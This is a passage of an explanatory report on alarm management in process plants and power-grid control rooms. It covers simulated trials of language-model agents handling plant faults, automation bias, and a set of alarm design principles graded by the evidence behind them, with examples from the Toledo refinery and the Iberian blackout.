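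In one of those unchecked runs, the agent made things worse. The drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the agent lowered the target for its liquid level. The controller therefore drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began. Without an agent, it would have lasted about 36 minutes. With the simulation check, the agent instead cut the feed and reduced the flow returning to the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

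More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a separate test on six difficult scenarios, the researchers gave the models an operating manual and extra details about the controllers, but in several runs the models still proposed drawing more liquid from a drum that was running dry. All four models in the main experiment were small, so stronger models might choose better.

The most serious limit is time. The simulated plant stood still while the agents decided, so slow decisions had no consequences. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds on average without a check and 28 seconds with the rules. Mistral with the simulation check took 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. When the pump that returns liquid to the column tripped, the plant stopped in about seven minutes. The monitor needed up to two of those minutes to confirm the fault, so Mistral's decision would have come too late on a running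 plant.

The simulation check also used an exact copy of the plant, which no owner has. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

Nobody approved the agents' commands during the experiment. A person decided in advance what the agents could do, and a simulated shift operator reset the protection after the faults had ended. In the four scenarios where the column lost most of its cooling, no single permitted action could keep the plant within its limits, so the right response was to stop trying to recover it and instead escalate to an operator. A real operator would then take over with only a few minutes left, after the agents had already changed the plant, possibly several times.

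### What control rooms use in 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of AI on power grids. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe how grid companies use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants, which helps them schedule other power plants. Utilities in New York also use AI to predict outages and inspect equipment. A bad forecast can still mislead an operator, but it is not a recommendation to operate a particular switch or valve.

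Advice is newer and less common. TenneT uses GridOptions to plan up to a day ahead. In April 2026 the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented GridCompanion. The German electrical engineering association VDE (2026) says it helps control-room staff with analysis and does not intervene in the grid. RTE staff are testing language models that set up and run grid simulations on request. Their paper, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), presents this as a first step and a testbed for studies under human supervision.

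AI is used for direct control mainly on narrow tasks. In 2023 the automation supplier Yokogawa and the Japanese company ENEOS Materials announced that a chemical plant had adopted machine-learning software to control a distillation column, after a trial of nearly a year. Agents like OperAItor's have a much broader task, because they diagnose a fault and choose among many remedies. OperAItor has done this only in simulation.

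To reconstruct what any of these systems did, investigators would need more than the final recommendation after an accident. They would also need the readings the software received, the version that was running, the options it rejected, what the operator saw and what the operator then did. OperAItor stores every exchange with its language models so that researchers can replay a decision, and its rule-based checks record the evidence in a log designed to reveal tampering. Picault and Goubet likewise want grid studies with AI to be auditable. These design choices in research software don't show that utilities could reconstruct a decision made in their own control rooms. The inventories that New York's regulator ordered may list the systems in use, but they can't show whether the logs are complete. The Spanish blackout is a reason for caution, since some owners had no fault records even for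 conventional equipment.

### Relief or another thing to watch?

Supporters of AI in control rooms point first to the growing workload. In Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an executive at OATI, which sells an assistant for grid operators, says people are managing more data and more scenarios at a faster pace. Bessa adds that conventional tools can be too slow to find the best way to reconfigure a grid in real time.

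There is some evidence for both kinds of relief. Students with AI advice reacted faster and felt less burdened, and OperAItor's fastest agents chose a response within seconds. But the students' plants recovered about equally well with and without the advice, and nobody timed OperAItor against an operator. The most valuable claim is that AI helps experienced operators through a real alarm flood, and these trials did not measure that directly.

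Critics worry that the assistant becomes one more thing to watch. The students' answers give this some support, since they tended to rate the AI as an additional load even though their overall workload was lower. Marot and colleagues limited alerts because of this risk, but they measured how sparingly the software issued alerts, not how it affected anyone's attention.

A larger worry is that operators will approve advice without properly checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. In a control room, checking a diagnosis may mean opening several diagrams or phoning someone outside, which is harder during an alarm flood.

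Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks from their own field, while most of the others used online workers with little stake in the result or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Where experts did familiar work and still showed the bias, it was much weaker. Operators know their process and have a strong interest in getting it right, so results from online workers probably overstate the bias among operators. But the experts in these studies may have had more time to think than an operator who has two minutes before a trip.

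The claim that AI advice erodes skill is the least tested. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect such a loss, but a trial with sessions of under 20 minutes can't detect one that takes years, and students who have never run a plant have little skill to lose. Researchers would need to follow the same operators for years and sometimes test them without the software. TenneT's eight senior operators would be a small but useful group to start with, since they learned to plan around congestion before they had GridOptions.

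## Which design principles does the evidence support?

Most engineers who design alarm systems work from published guidance that is based more on experience than on experiments. The trials and accidents described so far support some of this advice well, but some of it has never been tested.

### Who wrote the guidance

EEMUA first published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth and current edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has new material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). That material should make the guide more useful for pipelines and grids.

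The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. ISA planned to start on the next version in 2023 but had not listed a new edition in its standards news by mid-2026. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the second edition of the international counterpart, IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, in 2022.

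The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the third revision of its design review guidelines, NUREG-0700, in 2020. The UK safety regulator, HSE, has five short principles. For more detail, it refers readers to EEMUA 191 and to NUREG-0700, which it considers usable in every industry.

All five agree that an alarm should direct the operator to something that needs timely attention, that its limit should leave enough time to respond, that its priority should be clear, and that the whole system should suit what people can do.

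This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guides are closely related. The two chairs of ISA's alarm committee also led the work on the first IEC standard, which ISA then used as the starting point for its 2016 edition. EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with EEMUA 191. The nuclear guidelines have more experimental support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the Halden simulator study partly to check some of its existing guidelines, and then to extend them.

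### Three alarms under review

Alarm rationalisation applies the guidance to a particular plant. A small team, usually including an experienced operator and an engineer who knows the process, goes through the alarms one at a time. IEC sets out the steps in order: justify the alarm, set its limit, give it a priority, assign it to a class of alarms with similar needs (such as regular testing), review the results, and remove the rejected alarms.

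The table applies the main questions to three alarms from the plant with two cooling-water pumps. The second alarm, from a pressure gauge on pump A itself, was not in the earlier example.

| | Pump A stopped | Pump A outlet pressure low | Gas flow to neighbouring unit low |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the operator do? | Try one restart. If it fails, cut the reactor feed and the compressor's load. | If the pump is running, send someone to check for a blocked inlet. If it is off, nothing. | Phone the neighbouring unit. |
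| What happens otherwise? | The compressor trips, and then the reactor feed. | The pump may be damaged. | The neighbour's own alarm sounds anyway. |
| How long is there? | About three and a half minutes | About an hour | No time, as the flow has already dropped |
| Decision | Keep, at high priority | Keep, at low priority, and suppress while the pump is off | Delete, and record the event in the log |

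Asking how long the operator has to respond can expose problems elsewhere in the system. The pump alarm appears 58 seconds late because the control system polls the pump house only once a minute. If the pump house reported a trip immediately, the operator would gain almost a minute without more false alarms. The team should also ensure that the alarm does not go off when an operator stops the pump on purpose.

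The software for the outlet-pressure alarm should use the motor's current, not the command sent to the motor, to determine whether the pump is off. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed only the command sent to a valve misled operators about the valve's position. Relying on the command here could hide a real alarm on a running pump.

The gas-flow alarm fails as an alarm because the operator's only task is to pass on information. CSB, summarising ISA-18.2, gives this as an example of an alarm that could move to another system. But before deleting it, the team should ask which faults only this alarm would reveal. A leak between the compressor and the neighbouring unit would also lower the flow. If the compressor's outlet-pressure alarm would detect the leak sooner, the team can delete the gas-flow alarm. Otherwise, the team should keep it and suppress it only while the compressor is off.

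Alarm priorities depend on how the team describes the consequences. David Strobhar, who co-edited the rationalisation clause of ISA-18.2, complains in Chemical Processing that staff trace every alarm to the worst outcome they can imagine, so everything becomes urgent. His example is a high level in the drum at the top of a distillation column. The direct consequence is that liquid carries over into the next vessel, which has its own alarm and will trip the compressor, so the team should not rank the drum alarm as if it meant a destroyed compressor and a fatal fire.

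That is sensible advice for ranking alarms, but it works only if the next safeguard exists and operators let it act. The final sequence at Toledo began with a high level in this kind of drum. An operator opened another route for the naphtha to avoid tripping a compressor, and the vessels on that route had no automatic protection against overfilling. A team should therefore record the direct consequence and also check whether the next safeguard exists and whether operators are likely to let it act.

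### The usual targets

| Measure | Usual target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | About one alarm in ten minutes | IChemE Safety Centre |
| Peak rate | No more than ten alarms in ten minutes | Several industry guides, cited by CSB |
| Share of time in flood | Less than about 1%, over at least 30 days | ISA-18.2, quoted by CSB |
| Priority mix | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high | IChemE Safety Centre |

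EEMUA also rates alarm loads after a major upset. It considers 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes hard to cope with, and above 100 it expects operators to give up on the alarm system. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, recommends a special review whenever the peak passes 50. These figures, too, would need recalibrating for a power grid.

### How a good month can hide a terrible shift

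A 30-day month contains 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a plant can spend 43 of them in flood and still meet the 1% target. Suppose one plant has 43 floods of 12 alarms each, scattered over the month, and another has a single flood that lasts just over seven hours and brings 100 alarms every ten minutes. Outside the floods, both plants have one alarm every ten minutes.

Both plants meet the 1% target. The first averages 1.1 alarms per ten minutes over the month and the second just under 2, which EEMUA would consider manageable. But an operator at the second plant has had 4,300 alarms in one shift. The 1% measure counts a period with 11 alarms the same as one with 281, and neither it nor the average shows whether the bad periods were close together.

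Figures from the Toledo refinery, which CSB published in its accident report, show how little a quiet month can reveal:

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of ten-minute periods in flood |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| February | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| July (restart after a long outage) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September (day of the fire) | 254.50 | 68.75% |

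In January and February the refinery comfortably met both targets. CSB warns that the restart may have distorted July's figures, but July was probably the most informative month of the year for predicting an emergency, because it showed what the alarm system did when the process was changing quickly. An owner who excluded July as unusual would have lost that evidence.

ISA-18.2 calls for owners to analyse the number of alarm floods, how long each lasts, how many alarms it contains and its peak rate, but it sets no targets for these measures. In June 2024 CSB asked ISA to add targets, including at least a limit on the peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) lists the request as open, with an acceptable response, on 13 May 2025. ISA had said it intended to make the change and had supplied a plan and timetable. The request still seems to be open, since CSB's *Recent Recommendation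 Status Updates* showed no change to it in October 2026.

The refinery moved faster. Its new owner first issued an alarm policy that still judged floods by the share of each month they took up. CSB asked for more, and its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* of December 2024 records that the company now measures floods daily as well as monthly. Staff review every occasion when a desk exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The company also reported that rationalisation had significantly improved the alarms for the crude oil unit, but the summary gives no figures to show by how much.

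### Nine principles and their grades

Owners can use targets to check whether there is a problem, but not to decide what to change. For that decision, the next table grades nine design principles by the evidence for them. "Experiment" means a controlled trial found some benefit. "Accidents" means investigators found the principle missing in a real failure and thought its absence mattered. "Judgement" means the only support is expert opinion or reasoning.

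| Principle | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give every alarm a defined response | Experiment, mostly with students | Months of expert time |
| Suppress alarms according to the plant's state, and keep them available | Experiment for suppression; judgement for keeping access | A wrong state signal hides a real alarm |
| Put a fixed overview beside a time-ordered list | Experiment and accidents | Screen space |
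| Group consequential alarms under their cause | Judgement | A second fault can disappear into the group |
| Check independently that the alarm system works | Accidents | Another device to maintain |
| Act automatically where people can't respond in time | Accidents | Unnecessary trips, which can spread a failure |
| Make AI show its uncertainty and hand over early | Judgement | More alerts to watch |
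| Match authority to responsibility | Accidents | Some needless shutdowns |
| Practise on realistic floods | Accidents | Simulator and staff time |

An "experiment" grade doesn't make a principle more important than the others. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which a grid's alarm software fails without warning, so accidents may always be the best evidence for some principles.

### Deciding what reaches the operator

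An alarm with no defined response distracts operators without helping them. The best evidence for removing such alarms comes from the trial at the simulated formaldehyde plant, where participants with rationalised alarms kept control more often during an alarm flood. But rationalisation changed several things at once, so the trial can't show that defined responses made the difference. The experienced crews at Halden did about as well with the useless alarms as without them. The benefit is therefore probably largest for newer operators and for control rooms with few other sources of information.

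At ten minutes per alarm, a team would need almost 670 hours, or about four months of full-time meetings, to review 4,000 alarms. An owner who can't spare that much time could start with the alarms that appeared in the last few alarm floods.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms at times when they aren't useful. In Fink's experiment, operators missed half as many unusual alarms when software hid the ones that normally follow a trip. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from the oil and gas producers' association, describes the 2018 gas-well blowout at Pryor Trust in Oklahoma, where the rig's alarm system was poorly suited to the different operations involved in drilling a well. The drillers on both the day and night shifts switched off the whole system. If they had left it on, it would have raised numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before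 the blowout.

Switching the alarms off was a serious error, but the CSB concluded that the system would not have given the driller an effective warning anyway. IOGP recommends defining each operating state, with its own limits and rules for moving to the next.

Deciding which state applies is the difficult part. Software can easily distinguish a running pump from a stopped one, but a plant in trouble may be partly shut down and match none of the states its engineers defined. In that case, it is safer for the software to show too many alarms than too few.

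The main reason to keep suppressed alarms available is that operators at Halden used them to confirm events and to check other alarms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds that designers can't anticipate every disturbance, so a suppressed alarm may turn out to matter. Its researchers also note that looking for suppressed alarms adds work at a busy time.

### Arranging the screen

The fixed overview has the broadest support of the nine principles. Kragt's experiment and the Halden operators' comments both favour it, though the operators had trouble spotting new alarms when too many tiles were lit. Adding a time-ordered list of alarms makes up for this.

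Accident investigators have called for displays that compare the flow into a vessel with the flow out. HSE did so after the Milford Haven accident, and CSB did so after an overfilled tower led to an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. In 2022, BP's Toledo refinery still had no such display for the tower and the drum that overflowed there. The equivalent on a grid would be the display of reactive reserve that the European panel recommended after the Iberian blackout. Both kinds of display show operators how much room is left, which a list of exceeded limits can't show.

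There is little direct evidence for grouping alarms by cause. In the cooling-water example, this design would show "Pump A stopped" with the ten resulting alarms collapsed beneath it. The pipeline experiments in Louisiana grouped alarms by priority instead, and the tests of root-cause software mostly measured how often the software was right. Neither shows whether operators diagnose faults better when alarms are grouped by cause.

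The main danger of grouping alarms under one fault is that it can hide a second. The column's pressure alarm belongs with the pump fault, but its early arrival was also a sign that the condenser was fouled. If the software groups it with the pump fault, operators may not ask why the pressure rose so fast. Designers could reduce this risk by leaving an alarm outside the group when it comes sooner, or its reading goes further, than the main fault would explain. That requires a model of how quickly each effect should follow the fault. A plant without such a model could start with simpler grouping, such as one common alarm for several related sensors, which CSB says the Toledo refinery's new alarm policy allows.

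### When the operator doesn't know, or knows too late

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio did not know for about an hour and a half that their alarm software had stopped. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the software sends every few seconds to a separate device. If the signal stops, the device sounds its own horn.

FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck in a loop while other programs kept running, so a heartbeat from one of the others would not have revealed the failure. A better check sends a test reading through the same path as a real one and confirms that it triggers an alarm. The check should also show when people have turned alarms off, as the drillers did at Pryor Trust. This check costs little compared with implementing the other principles.

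To decide whether an action should be automatic, designers can compare the time available with the time the operator needs. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to notice the "Pump A stopped" alarm, a minute to understand it and 40 seconds to act, and the compressor's oil then takes another minute to stop warming. That is three minutes in total, and the compressor trips after about three and a half. One phone call would use up the remaining 30 seconds. A more robust design would reduce the compressor's load automatically whenever a cooling pump trips and leave the operator to check the result and look for the cause.

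The Toledo and Spain cases both support this principle. An interlock could have closed the valve that overfilled the tower at the Toledo refinery, and in Spain only automatic equipment could have acted in the last 22 seconds. CSB also asked the American Petroleum Institute to publish guidance on preventing vessel overflows. The Institute had prepared a draft, but CSB still counted the request as open in July 2026 (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

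But the failure in Spain also shows the danger of automating carelessly. Power plants there disconnected to protect their own equipment, which pushed the voltage higher for those still connected. Protection that suits one machine can harm the network, so someone has to study what happens when many devices act at once.

By the same arithmetic, AI control software should warn the operator before it runs out of options, because an operator who takes over at that point has the least time and knows the least about what has changed. The grid software competition described earlier showed that programs can sometimes warn of their own failure in useful time, but no operators took part, so the principle is graded as judgement. The warning also has to include enough information to act on, such as what the software has already tried and how long the plant is likely to last, because otherwise it adds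 another alarm without a defined response.

### Authority and practice

After Toledo, CSB asked the refinery's owner to make clear that staff are expected, not just allowed, to stop unsafe work, particularly during an alarm flood, and to train them in how to do it. CSB thought that shutting down the crude unit, or circulating its oil without fresh feed, would probably have let staff cope with the alarms and find the open valve.

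A written trigger could make that decision easier. An owner might require a unit to go to a safe state if the alarm rate stays above 50 per ten minutes for half an hour and nobody can name the cause. At Toledo the rate was above 50 for a total of four hours before the fire. The night shift was on duty for only about two of those hours, so the trigger would probably have applied during the day shift, when managers were still debating a shutdown.

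The trigger figures are invented, and an owner would have to test them against past alarm floods. A rule based on an alarm count can also misfire when alarms chatter, because a noisy sensor could then stop the process. At Toledo, six alarms repeated so often between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. that they produced 47% of the total. Shutdowns carry their own risks, so owners should fix chattering alarms before adopting such a rule.

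The case for practising alarm floods rests on crews who had not practised them. Enbridge had never trained its control-room staff as a team, and the operators at Three Mile Island had done only 5% of their training on a simulator. In the Louisiana experiments, professionals handled 20 alarms in ten minutes about twice as fast as students. That shows the value of experience, but not that a few days in a simulator can provide it. A trial could test this by comparing crews who have practised alarm floods with crews who have spent the same time on ordinary training.

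Realistic practice would include the conditions that made the real accidents hard to handle, such as a false reading, a shift change halfway through, a colleague who is confident but wrong about the cause, or an alarm system that has stopped working without any warning. It should also let crews practise deciding to shut down, with someone playing a manager who would rather keep the system running.

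### Could a review delete the alarm that matters?

Strobhar writes in Chemical Processing that none of the alarm-related events he has examined came from the lack of an alarm, while several costly ones came from having too many. He thinks many operators are wrong to fear that they will need an alarm they agreed to remove.

Taken literally, that doesn't match the accidents in this field. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms at all, Three Mile Island had no alarm for blocked emergency feedwater, and at Toledo the gas detector's alarm never reached the control room. But those alarms were missing because of failed software, a design omission and a wrongly configured detector, not because a review had considered and rejected them. Strobhar's experience therefore offers some reassurance about deleting alarms after careful review, though he sells this kind of work and mistaken deletions might be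 hard to notice.

Deleting alarms can be worth the risk of losing an important one. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 alarms arrive in ten minutes, one of them identifies the fault, and the operator has time to read 20. If they come in no useful order, the operator has a 20% chance of reading the right one. Deleting 50 useless alarms raises the chance to 40%. With a 5% risk that the reviewers deleted the important alarm by mistake, the chance would still be 38%. They would have to make that mistake half the time to cancel out the benefit.

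The calculation gives a different answer on a quiet system. If only 20 alarms arrive, the operator can read them all, so deleting some gains little, while a mistaken deletion does as much harm as on a busy system. The calculation also assumes that operators read alarms at random, but in practice priorities and experience guide them. Owners with frequent alarm floods have the most to gain from deletion. A control room with a handful of alarms a day, like the London railway control room, has little reason to take the risk.

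Engineers often begin an alarm clean-up with the alarms that sound most often, but deleting these can remove useful information. In the last 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. It sounded 22 times in one minute. It was probably the most useful alarm on the screen, because naphtha was taking that route, yet CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. A deadband or an off-delay would have kept the alarm but made it sound once and stay on.

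CSB concluded that more use of deadbands and delays would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and that operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha. The alarm counts support the first conclusion. The control system raised 765 alarms from 203 sources in those 75 minutes, so removing the repeats would have cut the total by almost three-quarters. But the operators would still have received about 27 alarms every ten minutes, close to the rate at which professionals with no other duties began to fall behind, and these operators were also running a refinery largely by hand. It is therefore less certain that they would have found the open valve in time.

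The night shift at Toledo lost sight of two important alarms because an operator had shelved them, which means hiding them for a limited time. Both were high-level alarms on the gas plant's tower, and the operator shelved them while it was filling. This was understandable, since the operator had sent naphtha there on purpose and knew the level was high. But the alarms could then no longer remind anyone that the tower was still filling. The refinery allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours, while the tower overflowed within half an hour of the valve opening. A safer design would base the time limit on how fast each vessel can fill, and would bring the alarm back early if the condition got worse.

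Reviewers can treat deleting an alarm as a last resort. Many troublesome alarms need only a deadband, a better limit or suppression in certain states. For the rest, reviewers can replay past alarm floods without the alarm and see whether operators would have lost anything they used. That test covers only faults that have already happened, so it makes sense to keep logging the deleted alarm's signal where operators can open it, and to check the log after the next flood.
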